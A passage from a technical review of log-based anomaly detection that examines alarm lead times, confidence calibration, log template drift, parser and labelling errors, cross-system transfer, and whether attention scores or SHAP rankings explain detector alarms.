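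A stricter test counts an alarm as early only if someone could use it to diagnose the problem. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (Mysore, 2026) applies such a test to LOGOS, a system that links log messages through the identifiers they share. Mysore ran LOGOS on logs from 25 real outages and had a language model attempt a diagnosis from each alert. The lead time is the time between the reported start of the incident and the first alert that gave the model its best diagnosis.

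The median lead time was 16 hours across the 20 outages that the model diagnosed at least partially. Ten of those diagnoses were only partial, meaning they identified the right subsystem but not the faulty component. In one case, a partial diagnosis was possible 86 hours before the outage, but the signal had disappeared by 14 hours before it.

LOGOS also reduced the median number of alerts in the last seven days from 1,658 to 12. However, the final graph of linked messages for an outage has a median size of 134 megabytes, so these alerts take longer to read than ordinary ones.

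More importantly, all the logs came from systems that later failed, so Mysore's test cannot show how many alerts LOGOS would raise in a month without an outage. The lead times also depend on hindsight, because an operator 16 hours before an outage could not tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible wrong one.

### Whether a confident score deserves trust

Many detectors attach a probability to each verdict, and an operator might use it to decide which windows to skip. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual test sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

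ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. LogCDM has a calibration error of 0.020 on HDFS and 0.055 on BGL.

A detector can have a low average calibration error and still make confident mistakes. Suppose it classifies 9,990 windows correctly with a confidence of 0.999 and 10 incorrectly with a confidence of 0.99. Its calibration error is about 0.00001, but the scores would give an operator no reason to doubt the ten wrong results.

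Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, find that five supervised detectors, including LogRobust and NeuralLog, are often highly confident when they are wrong. Average confidence on wrong verdicts exceeded 0.9 in 15 of the 20 combinations of detector and dataset, and was 0.987 for LogRobust on the BGL dataset. On BGL, the detectors were generally more confident when they missed an anomaly than when they raised a false alarm. Larger networks did not reduce this overconfidence. In one series of models with F1 above 0.999, confidence on errors rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the network grew.

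The proposed remedy, LoRD, compares the detector's internal representation of a window with those of windows it classified correctly. If the resemblance is poor, LoRD lowers the confidence towards 0.5 but leaves the classification unchanged. With LoRD, average confidence on errors fell to between 0.50 and 0.70.

Part of that improvement comes from the design, since LoRD sets doubtful verdicts to about 0.5, which the measure rewards. LoRD also concentrates on missed anomalies. With LogRobust on Spirit, confidence in the false alarms remained at 0.90. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unstable when it has few known errors to learn from, which is likely where anomalies are rare.

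Someone still has to inspect the windows classified as normal with low confidence, and there can be many of these because normal windows far outnumber anomalies. If LoRD lowered the confidence of 1% of the correctly classified normal windows in the 100-line Thunderbird test, the operator would have to read about 200 extra windows to look for a handful of missed anomalies.

Calibration also does not hold when the proportion of anomalies changes. Suppose 10% of windows in a dataset are anomalous, and half of the windows that score 0.5 are anomalies. If the proportion of anomalies drops to 0.136%, but normal and anomalous windows each look the same as before, only about 1% of windows with that score will be anomalies.

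## New log messages, parsing errors and wrong labels

A detector that works when installed can fail later, even if its own code stays the same, because developers keep changing the log messages it reads. Zhang and colleagues followed one Microsoft online service through eight versions. By version 8.0, 30.3% of its log templates were new or reworded compared with version 1.0. The number of templates had grown from 2,204 to 2,763, so at least 559 of the roughly 840 changed templates were new rather than reworded.

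A small change to logging code can alter the logs of almost every session. When Zhang and colleagues compared logs from two days about a month apart, more than 90% of the template sequences were new. A single added message, `Setting OCSSession as *`, accounted for 84.2% of the new sequences. A detector that flags unfamiliar sequences would have flagged nearly all sessions, mostly because of this message.

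### One reworded message in two detectors

Developers of the Microsoft service changed the first of these templates into the second:

```
Creating and opening new * channel factory
Creating and opening new * channel factory for bindingId *
```

The new words only add detail about the same event, but Drain groups messages by word count before comparing them. The old message has seven words and the new one has ten, counting each asterisk as a word, so Drain never compares the two and creates a new template with a new number.

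DeepLog predicts template numbers and can never predict a new one, so it raises an alarm every time the program opens a channel factory. The unknown number also becomes part of the history used for later predictions, which may then be wrong too. A detector that uses count vectors has no place in its vector for the new template, and the count for the old one drops to zero, as if an expected message had gone missing.

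LogRobust represents a template by the meaning of its words. It discards "and" and "for", splits "bindingId" into two words, and averages the word vectors, giving more weight to rare words. Five of the seven remaining words are the same as before. If all seven had equal weight and unrelated vectors, the cosine similarity of the old and new templates would be √(5/7), or about 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The classifier therefore receives nearly the input it was trained on. The actual similarity would probably be lower, because "binding" may well be a rare word and so get more weight.

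This tolerance is a problem when the changed word alters the meaning of the message. A detector that ignores small differences in wording can treat "Verification succeeded" and "Verification failed" as equivalent.

### How much word meaning helps

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HDFS by adding or removing a few words in some templates, without changing what they meant. They trained every detector on unaltered sessions. Count-based detectors got one extra slot for all unknown templates, since they could not have run otherwise. These are the F1 scores, with results on unaltered test data in the first row:

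| Reworded share | Logistic regression | SVM | Invariant mining | PCA | LogRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

Logistic regression still caught 87% of the anomalies at the highest level of rewording, but its precision was 0.06, which implies well over 10,000 false alarms among 50,000 normal sessions. The extra slot was always empty in training, so the classifier could not learn to use it. The false alarms presumably came from the missing counts of familiar messages.

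The edits were artificial, and LogRobust's designers chose them. In a second test, which used real changes, Zhang and colleagues trained on one day of the Microsoft service's logs from June 2018 and tested on one day from July, with weekly updates in between. LogRobust had an F1 of 0.81, and the four older methods scored between 0.39 and 0.52. LogRobust caught 99% of the anomalies, but about three in ten of its alarms were false.

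*EvLog* (2023) uses an even more direct test, training a detector on logs from Spark 2 and testing it on logs from Spark 3. Its own detector, which must also handle the templates that parsers produce from the new messages, beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Labels also seem to help, since in *LLM meets ML* (2024) template changes hurt supervised detectors less than semi-supervised and unsupervised ones.

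### Messages with no earlier version

Word meaning is less useful when a message is entirely new. In the chronological BGL test by Xiao and colleagues, 1,222 of the 2,746 templates (44.5%) first appeared in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contained at least one of them. A detector that replaces every new template with a single "unknown" item therefore loses information about more than half of these windows.

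Xiao and colleagues' semantic model did better than their count models, but 418 of the new templates contained no words from the training vocabulary, so each became a vector of zeros. Public word vectors like LogRobust's would cover more ordinary English words, but they may not cover the component names and abbreviations that make up most of many log messages.

A new template can also be evidence of a fault, as the unseen-template rule showed on BGL. Some of the 1,222 new templates must therefore describe new faults, while others describe new routine work, and a detector has to tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues do not report what share of normal windows contain a new template, so we cannot tell from their figures how well new templates would predict faults.

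The count of new templates also depends on the parser. Talukdar and colleagues used the last fifth of the BGL log as test data and reported only 3% unseen templates in it. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the 3% refers to occurrences rather than distinct templates, or their parser merged more messages.

### How one bad template spreads

A parser can create "new" messages even when no developer has changed the code. Zhang and colleagues ran Drain on 7,401 messages from 82 logging statements in the Microsoft service, and it parsed 1,377 of them (18.6%) incorrectly. In most of these errors, Drain added or dropped a few words. In one case it dropped "resize" from a message about a memory buffer.

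The "rtc" error described earlier, in which Drain turned `alias [*]` into `alias [rtc]`, shows how such a mistake can affect anomaly detection. If a message with another alias then becomes a separate template, the counts for one event are split between two positions in the count vector. If the second alias first appears after training, DeepLog raises an alarm for it, although the program's behavior has not changed. The error affects every session that contains the message.

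Le and Zhang measured the effect by running five detectors on the output of four parsers. These are the F1 scores on BGL, with one-hour windows in time order:

| | Drain | Spell | AEL | IPLoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.427 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.700 |
| PLELog | 0.744 | 0.476 | 0.744 | 0.521 |
| LogRobust | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.833 |
| CNN | 0.908 | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.948 |

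No parser is best for every detector. LogRobust did best with Drain, while LogAnomaly and the CNN did worst with it. Le and Zhang conclude that detectors based on word meaning handle parsing errors better, but the choice of parser still affected LogRobust, which is one of these detectors. Its published rates work out to about one false alarm in 810 normal windows with Drain and 63 with IPLoM.

### Why parser accuracy is a poor guide

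An operator might respond by choosing the most accurate parser. *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021), which introduced NeuralLog, supports that choice with an experiment on BGL. Correcting the parsing errors by hand and rerunning an SVM and LogRobust showed that parsing accuracy affects detection.

Khan, Shin and colleagues (2023), however, found no strong relation between parser accuracy and detection F1 in a broader comparison, *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection*. They combined 13 parsers with seven detectors and took the correct templates from the source code. They measured parser accuracy in three ways, including grouping accuracy, the share of messages that the parser grouped exactly as the correct templates would. They then compared the parsers' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by detection F1. No correlation, on a scale from −1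 to 1, reached their threshold of 0.7 for a strong relation. On HDFS, DeepLog had an F1 score of 0.73 with a parser whose grouping accuracy was 0.37, but 0.10 with one whose grouping accuracy was 0.40.

Accuracy scores treat all messages as equally important, whereas a detector depends on the few that separate normal sessions from anomalous ones. Khan and colleagues call the property that matters distinguishability. If L_n is the set of normal sessions, L_a the set of anomalous ones and τ the parser, then τ keeps the two distinguishable when

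τ(L_n) ∩ τ(L_a) = ∅

A detector that reads only templates can separate normal sessions from anomalous ones only if no normal session has the same template sequence as an anomalous one after parsing. Suppose a normal session has templates 1 and 2 and an anomalous one has templates 3 and 2. If the parser merges 1 and 3, both sessions become the same sequence, and the detector cannot tell them apart. A parser can get most templates wrong without causing this problem, as long as normal and anomalous sessions still have different sequences.

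Khan and colleagues merged the most frequent log templates until at least one normal session became identical to an anomalous one, to test whether this overlap hurts detection. Average F1 on HDFS fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for DeepLog and from 0.635 to 0.226 for PLELog, but only from 0.876 to 0.832 for an SVM. Merging common templates also removes other information, so the overlap may not explain the whole loss.

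Splitting messages too finely also hurts detection. The LogCluster parser produced 39,998 templates on HDFS data that has 26. Almost everything was distinguishable, but DeepLog's F1 was 0.263 because few templates repeated often enough for it to learn from them.

The study doesn't show that parsing accuracy is irrelevant, since detection performance for PLELog and the SVM on HDFS had a correlation of about 0.65 with one of the accuracy measures. The Hadoop half of the evidence is weak because the test set had 11 runs, ten of them anomalous, and four detectors flagged all 11 regardless of the parser. The study's result is compatible with the NeuralLog experiment, because correcting the parsing errors that harm detection can improve it even if those errors cannot be identified from an overall accuracy score.

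Xiao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to parsing on BGL, although they didn't know the correct templates. With the training and test periods fixed, the average precision of their semantic XGBoost model ranged from 0.617 to 0.741 across four parser settings, a spread of 0.124. When the same model used counts, the spread was only 0.028. The best result came from the setting that merged messages most readily, perhaps because it left fewer unfamiliar templates. Part of the semantic model's spread may be chance, since retraining it with one of the parsers gave a standard deviation of 0.177.

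### Wrong labels in the training data

Le and Zhang also tested the effect of wrong training labels, using error rates from 1% to 10% and leaving the test data unchanged. They added anomalies to the training set for detectors that train only on normal logs, and changed labels for supervised detectors.

When 1% of the labels in HDFS were wrong, LogRobust's F1 fell by 37.2% and the CNN's by 36.2%, both from about 0.98 to a little over 0.6. LogAnomaly's F1 fell only from 0.915 to 0.897. When 10% of the labels were wrong, LogRobust scored 0.161 and the CNN scored 0.263.

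Much of the difference is probably because anomalies are rare. Le and Zhang write that they relabelled anomalies as normal, but they attribute the drop to normal sessions labelled as anomalies, which suggests that they changed labels in both directions. If they changed 1% of all HDFS training labels at random, about 4,500 normal sessions would be labelled as anomalies, alongside some 13,400 real ones. One in four of the classifier's examples of an anomaly would then be normal. If they changed 10%, almost four in five would be. A mislabelled session may also have the same log sequence as thousands of sessions labelled normal, which makes the problem worse.

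A forecasting detector has no anomaly class for wrong labels to contaminate, and a few mislabeled sessions among hundreds of thousands hardly change which messages usually come next. Le and Zhang also credit LogAnomaly's use of template counts, which gives it a second basis for its predictions. However, training on normal logs does not protect every design. The unseen-term detector failed when its training data was contaminated.

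Talukdar and colleagues report much smaller losses for LogCDM, the compact detector published in November 2026:

| Wrong labels | HDFS F1 | BGL F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 1% | 0.955 | 0.825 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.775 |

LogCDM first learns from normal sessions alone and then trains on a smaller labelled set, about 15% of the training data. Talukdar and colleagues attribute its resilience to that first stage and to label smoothing, which stops a network from fitting any label with full certainty. The comparison with LogRobust is loose because Talukdar and colleagues added errors only to the smaller labelled set, so the first stage still had clean data, and they did not rerun LogRobust under the same conditions.

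Both experiments add errors at random, while real labelling errors tend to be systematic. The first tags for the Sandia supercomputers missed ten categories of alert, and the HDFS team judged each count vector once, so one misjudgement would affect every session that shares it. A detector trained on such labels learns the mistake, and its score will not fall if the test labels contain the same mistake.

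### Moving a detector to another system

An operator with no labelled anomalies may want to use a detector trained on another system. If the detector takes template numbers or count vectors as input, this requires some mapping between the systems, because template 5 on one has nothing to do with template 5 on the other. Word vectors have the same number of dimensions on every system, so a classifier trained on one system can at least run on another.

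Xiao and colleagues trained XGBoost on one of their two datasets and tested it on the other. They varied two things that need no labels, namely the templates used to learn the word vectors and those used to decide how much weight each word gets. These are the average precision scores:

| Word vectors from | Word weights from | HDFS to BGL | BGL to HDFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training system | Training system | 0.191 | 0.089 |
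| Training system | New system | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| Both systems | Training system | 0.297 | 0.039 |
| Both systems | New system | 0.325 | 0.142 |
| Random ranking | | 0.101 | 0.029 |

The first row shows the realistic case, where a detector has no prior information about its new system. When the detector was moved from HDFS to BGL, 91.7% of the BGL templates contained no known word, and 67.3% of the windows became vectors of zeros. The classifier had to give all of these windows the same score, regardless of the events they contained.

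The best score on BGL, 0.325, is less than half that of the same kind of model trained on earlier BGL logs. More information did not always improve the score. When the model was transferred from BGL to HDFS, learning the word vectors from both systems while keeping the old word weights lowered the score to 0.039, close to that of a random ranking. All of these averages are uncertain. The standard deviation for the 0.325 is 0.159.

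HDFS and BGL are also an unusually hard pair to transfer between, because HDFS has 29 templates about storage blocks while BGL has thousands from an entire supercomputer. Xiao and colleagues used no word vectors from outside the two logs, so a detector with a broader vocabulary might lose less performance when moved between two similar systems.

### What retraining and adaptation recover

Retraining recovers the most performance when fresh labels are available. When Zhang and colleagues made very large changes to the HDFS logs, LogRobust's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.48, and they brought it back to 0.90 by continuing its training on newer data. They knew the correct labels because they had made the changes themselves, whereas an operator would first have to find and label anomalies in the new logs.

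Computing time is a minor obstacle by comparison. Xiao and colleagues parsed all of BGL in 54 seconds and trained a semantic XGBoost model in under two seconds. LogCDM's results show roughly how many labels a detector needs. Its F1 was 0.775 with 1% of the BGL training windows labelled (about 330), compared with 0.870 with the full labelled set of 5,000.

Updating the word vectors takes less work because it needs only the new templates. It improved Xiao and colleagues' results on BGL, but an operator can do it only after the new messages appear.

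Another option is to train the detector on several systems. *OneLog* (2021) reports that training on several projects instead of one raised F1 from 94.11% to 99.95% on HDFS with 30% artificial changes. The wider vocabulary presumably makes the detector less sensitive to any one change. However, artificial noise in HDFS is a milder test than the more than a thousand new templates in BGL.

Domain adaptation goes further by changing how the detector represents logs. The detector trains on labelled logs from the old system and unlabelled logs from the new one, and learns representations that make the two systems hard to tell apart. A boundary between normal and anomalous logs learned on the old system is then more likely to hold on the new one. LogBD combines domain adaptation with pretrained language models, and *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* describes it as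 effective on public data for both changed logs and transfer between systems. Another method, MetaLog, uses a small number of labels from the new system. Xiao and colleagues tested neither LogBD nor MetaLog, so their low transfer scores are little evidence of what adaptation can achieve.

### Trusted logs

All of these experiments concern accidental rather than deliberate changes. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that log collection, timestamps, parsing and labels are trustworthy. Security researchers often make a similar assumption. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, audited 38 papers on detectors that look for intrusions in a computer's records of its own activity. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the records or excluded tampering from their scope. None of the 38 specifies which conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records.

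## Whether an alarm points to its cause

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know why the detector raised it and why the system failed, and the two answers can differ. For example, a detector may react to the job errors that follow a broken network link. Highlighting those errors correctly explains the alarm, but it directs the operator to a symptom rather than to the broken link.

*LogRCA* (2024), which describes a method for finding root causes in the logs of distributed services, notes that an anomaly detector would skip some of the lines a team needs to understand a failure, because those lines record normal behaviour. A failure that spreads from service to service also leaves many anomalous lines that are only side effects. The root-cause method in *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* therefore works out which services were mainly involved and keeps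 only their lines.

Most detectors have no step that identifies the cause of an alarm. Detectors with an attention layer score every event in a window, but the event with the highest score is not necessarily the cause.

### Two tests of diagnostic faithfulness

In *Walk the Talk*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector's attention scores explain its alarms. They surveyed engineers who keep services running at a major cloud provider and used the answers to define a property they call diagnostic faithfulness. It has two parts. Diagnostic causality means that the detector's attention falls on root-cause events, and diagnostic consistency means that its prediction depends on the events it gives the most attention.

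The hit rate HR@k measures causality. After a detector is trained in the usual way, the events in each anomalous window are ranked by attention score, and HR@k is the share of windows with at least one root-cause event among the top k. The support rate (SR) measures consistency. The event with the highest score is removed, and the detector is run again to compare its confidence before and after. SR is the share of cases in which this comparison shows that the removed event supported the verdict.

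Suppose a window has five events with attention scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the third event is the root cause. Because that event has the second-highest score, the window is a miss for HR@1 and a hit for HR@3. If removing the second event lowers the detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, the second event contributed to the detector's decision even though it was not the root cause.

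These are the results on Thunderbird, in per cent:

| | HR@1 | HR@3 | HR@5 | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | 17.19 | 31.83 | 43.14 | 71.37 |
| PLELog | 17.36 | 29.09 | 38.44 | 70.69 |
| NeuralLog | 13.58 | 39.54 | 53.46 | 40.42 |
| SwissLog | 6.67 | 21.22 | 29.48 | 62.76 |
| Average | 13.70 | 30.42 | 41.13 | 61.31 |

In about six windows out of seven, the event with the highest score was not a root cause. He and colleagues conclude that the detectors' alarms are unrelated to actual root causes and can't be trusted. That is too broad even for their own data, because the same four detectors did much better elsewhere. These averages are calculated from the published scores:

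| | HR@1 | HR@3 | HR@5 | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 13.7 | 30.4 | 41.1 | 61.3 |
| BGL | 37.8 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| System A (industrial) | 48.1 | 59.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |

On System A, PLELog and NeuralLog each ranked a root-cause event first in 52% of windows. That might be useful to an operator, depending on how often a random ranking would do the same.

### What a random ranking would score

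*Walk the Talk* does not say who labelled the root-cause events or by what rule, how long the windows were, or what a random ranking would score. The public copies of BGL and Thunderbird have alert tags but no root-cause labels, so someone must have either added root-cause labels or treated the alert tags as root causes.

The chance level is easy to work out once the number of root-cause events is known. If m of the n events in a window are root causes, a random ranking has a hit rate of

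HR@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from n. Here are some examples, in per cent:

| Events in window | Root-cause events | HR@1 | HR@3 | HR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 27 | 42 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 28 | 45 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 51 | 72 |

If 10 of 100 events, or two of 20, were root causes, random guessing would come close to the detectors' average hit rates on Thunderbird of 13.7, 30.4 and 41.1. The detectors would be well above chance if only one event in 20 were a root cause, and well below it if four were. The published hit rates are compatible with all three possibilities: near, above or below chance.

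Windows of 20 events are a reasonable guess, because *United We Stand* (He, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by largely the same team, used that length on the same three systems. If that length applies here too, precision at k, another of the published measures, gives a firmer comparison. *LEMMA-RCA* (2024), which He and colleagues cite for their measures, defines it as the number of root causes in the top k divided by k, or by the total number of root causes, m, if m is smaller. A random ranking of n events then averages k/n or m/n, whichever is larger. For the top five of 20 events, this is at least 25% however the events were labelled. On Thunderbird, SwissLog scored 19.9%, PLELog 30.1%, LogRobust 32.2% and NeuralLog 43.1%. SwissLog's attention would therefore be worse than random, while the other three would exceed the 25% minimum by between 5 and 18 points.

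The BGL scores make it doubtful that the labels are simply the alert tags. BGL has about 348,000 tagged lines, and *NLLog* counts 4,802 anomalous windows of 100 lines, so an anomalous window has 73 tagged lines on average. The share would be no lower with shorter windows. Picking one line at random would hit a tagged line 73% of the time, but the detectors average 38%. Perhaps the labels mark far fewer lines than the tags do, or the researchers merged repeated messages. If neither is true, the detectors' attention falls on tagged lines less often than a random choice would, which would be more surprising than the result the paper reports.

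A hit rate of 14% can also be compared with the results of methods built to find root causes. *United We Stand* tests several on Thunderbird, giving them every anomalous window whether or not a detector had flagged it. LogFaultFlagger ranked a root cause first in 19.8% of windows, LogRCA in 21.0% and Eadro in 28.4%. If the two studies use the same labels, LogRobust's 17.2% is not far behind these methods. The dataset and its labels would then explain much of the low score, although a new system in the same paper reaches 68.6%.

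The companion study also includes AFAFormer, a detector that locates root causes from its attention scores alone. Its HR@1 was 72.7% on BGL and 69.7% on System A, well ahead of LogFaultFlagger, LogRCA and Eadro on both, so attention can find labelled root causes on some systems. On Thunderbird its HR@1 was 12.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points over five runs. *Walk the Talk* reports single figures with no such measure of spread, so a gap of a few points between two detectors there may be noise.

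In practice, an operator gets an explanation only if the detector raises an alarm. When *United We Stand* passed on only the windows a detector had flagged, the average HR@1 of four systems on Thunderbird fell from 20.5% to 14.8%, and HR@5 fell from 61.6% to 44.4%.

Two of the figures in *Walk the Talk* must also be wrong under the usual definitions. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes 1 divided by the rank of the first correct root cause and averages it over all cases. For LogRobust on Thunderbird, 17.19% of cases have their first hit at rank 1. Another 14.64% have it at rank 2 or 3 and so add at least a third each, and 11.31% have it at rank 4 or 5 and add at least a fifth. The MRR cannot be lower than

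17.19 + 14.64/3 + 11.31/5 = 24.3

but the paper prints 20.76. A misprint for 30.76 would fit, since PLELog has similar hit rates and an MRR of 29.66. PLELog's row for BGL has 51.27 under two different measures, which looks like a copying slip. Neither error changes the hit rates.

### What the support rate leaves out

The written definition of support in *Walk the Talk* is the reverse of the usual one. Normally, an event supports a detector's verdict if removing the event makes the detector less confident. *Walk the Talk* says that such an event suppressed the verdict, and that an event supported the verdict if removing it makes the detector more confident.

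The written definition of support is probably a mistake. He and colleagues train their own detector, FaithLog, with a penalty of 1 + p′ − p, where p is its confidence before the top event is removed and p′ its confidence afterwards. Minimising this penalty trains FaithLog to become less confident when the event is removed. FaithLog also has the highest support rate on all three datasets, which makes sense only if a fall in confidence counts as support. Under the written definition, the detectors' average support rate of 61% on Thunderbird would mean that removing the top event usually made them more confident.

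A larger problem is that the support rate counts only whether confidence fell, not by how much. A fall from 0.9990 to 0.9989 counts as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.10. If removing an event moved the confidence up or down at random, the support rate would be about 50%. LogRobust and PLELog score about 71% on Thunderbird, which is clearly above that if the test covered more than a few dozen windows. NeuralLog's 40% is below it, so removing its top event raised its confidence in more than half of the windows.

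The missing comparison is with removing a random event. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) made this comparison for text classifiers by setting the highest attention weight to zero, doing the same to a randomly chosen weight, and counting how often each change flipped the classifier's decision. In many cases, neither change flipped it. A support rate of 71% would mean much more if the rate for random removal were 50% than if it were 70%. A random-removal rate of 70% is possible if removing almost any message from an anomalous window makes the window look more normal.

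Repeated messages can also distort tests that remove a log entry and measure the change in the detector's confidence. When a disk writes the same error 70 times in a window, the detector may rely entirely on that error, but removing one copy leaves 69, so its confidence may hardly change. A tiny rise would count against the detector even though its attention was on the right error.

It also isn't always clear which event has the "highest" score. LogRobust's attention scores can run from −1 to 1, so an event with a score of −0.9 has a large weight but ranks near the bottom when events are sorted by signed score. NeuralLog's transformer has many sets of attention weights, which relate items to one another and don't provide one score per event. He and colleagues do not say how they handled either case, or whether the support rate covers only alarms or also includes windows classified as normal.

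### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers had argued for years over whether attention explains a model's predictions before anyone applied these tests to logs. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied Bi-LSTM networks with an attention layer on film reviews, news, hospital notes and other text. LogRobust has the same broad design. They reasoned that if attention shows which words a prediction depends on, it should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing it should change the prediction.

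Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the words and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was between 0.35 and 0.47 on six of the seven classification datasets and about 0.1 on the seventh. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average was between 0.65 and 0.81. Jain and Wallace suggest that the difference arises because recurrent layers mix information from neighbouring words. LogRobust's recurrent layers do the same with neighbouring log messages.

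Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words, and often the output barely changed. They also searched for very different weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. A highlighted word could therefore suggest a reason that the prediction didn't depend on.

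Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. In these notes, a few words are almost enough to determine the diagnosis, and changing the attention did change the prediction. BGL is more like this case than HDFS is, because a single message in BGL usually reveals the anomaly, so attention is probably more informative there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding on weak agreement but disputed the experiment with substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but these weights could not be moved as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had been.

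They also tested whether the attention weights are useful outside the network by fixing them inside a simple model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, the simple model had an F1 of 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.404 with equal weights for all words and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to weight the words differently. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter.

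Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks would be easy to run on a log detector. The first replaces the learned attention with equal weights to see whether the score drops. On a set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they argue that attention can't explain a model that works about as well without it. Given how well plain counts do on HDFS, this could easily be true of a log detector too. The second check retrains the model with several random seeds to see whether the attention stays on the same words. For patients without diabetes, it often shifted to different words. If a log detector highlights different messages after every retraining, operators have little reason to follow them.

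An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, applies this distinction to scoring and points out that agreement with human labels shows plausibility, not whether the model relied on the highlighted evidence. By that standard, only the support rate of *Walk the Talk* tests faithfulness. The hit rate tests agreement with labels, so a detector could score well on it while basing its verdicts on something else. Despite the name "diagnostic causality", the hit rate also doesn't establish causation, since nobody intervenes in the failing system to test what caused the failure.

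The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions is unlikely to end soon, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023). *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests avoiding it. Researchers who want to find the inputs a prediction depends on can use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients or removing inputs. Attention may not help people much anyway. In experiments with human participants, Akula and Zhu's *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) found that attention failed as an explanation even on tasks where it agreed with other measures of importance.

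### Removing and keeping sets of messages

Removing a whole set of messages at once avoids the problem with bursts. *ERASER* uses two such measures, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains in plain terms. If x is the full input, r the part that the explanation selects and p the model's confidence in its original verdict, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

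If an explanation is faithful, removing the selected part, r, greatly weakens the verdict (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only r barely changes it (low sufficiency). For the failing disk, r would be all 70 copies of the error. Unlike the support rate, both measures record how much the verdict changes.

A model can still pass these tests without a good explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a text classifier in a procedure that detects when part of the input has been removed and adjusts the classifier's confidence to score well on the test. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2. A log detector trained to lose confidence whenever its top event disappears could similarly learn to respond to the removal itself.

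In HDFS, removing a message from the log may also create an anomaly instead of hiding one, because a missing message can itself be the anomaly, as with the deletion bug. Methods that score the messages present in a session cannot point to a missing one.

### SHAP values on logs

SHAP is a popular way to divide a model's output among its inputs. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is calculated by adding the inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging over every possible order. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if a log contains either of two copies of an error. Removing one copy doesn't stop the alarm, so a removal test gives both copies zero credit. The Shapley calculation gives all the credit to whichever copy is added first, so averaging over the two orders gives each copy half.

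*NLLog* applies SHAP to HDFS and BGL. It turns each message into a sentence and each sentence into 384 numbers, then averages these over the session, giving more weight to rare words. A set of decision trees classifies the session. SHAP divides the trees' output among the 384 numbers, and NLLog then divides each number's share among the sentences in proportion to their contribution to that number. Only the first division has the exact properties of Shapley values. NLLog presents the sentence scores as a ranking, not as root-cause explanations.

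Several removal tests support the ranking. Removing the top-ranked sentences from correctly flagged windows lowered the probability of an anomaly by an average of 0.55 on BGL and almost 1 on HDFS. Top-ranked sentences consistently had more effect than random or bottom-ranked ones, a comparison the support rate doesn't include. But in a test that added sentences instead of removing them, the advantage of a single top-ranked sentence over a random one was only 0.029 on BGL and 0.072 on HDFS.

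The same ranking does badly at finding tagged lines. In 100-line BGL windows, none of the top five lines ever had an alert tag. The first tagged line had a median rank of 8, although one always appeared in the top 15. The paper attributes this to BGL anomalies appearing as clusters of related lines rather than single telling events. But clusters should make a hit more likely, because more tagged lines could rank first. If the ranking merges repeated sentences, a long burst would occupy only one place, which might explain some of the result. All the printed hit rates are also multiples of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten windows. Still, NLLog gives the clearest example on logs of an explanation that reflects the detector's decision without leading directly to the lines experts tagged.

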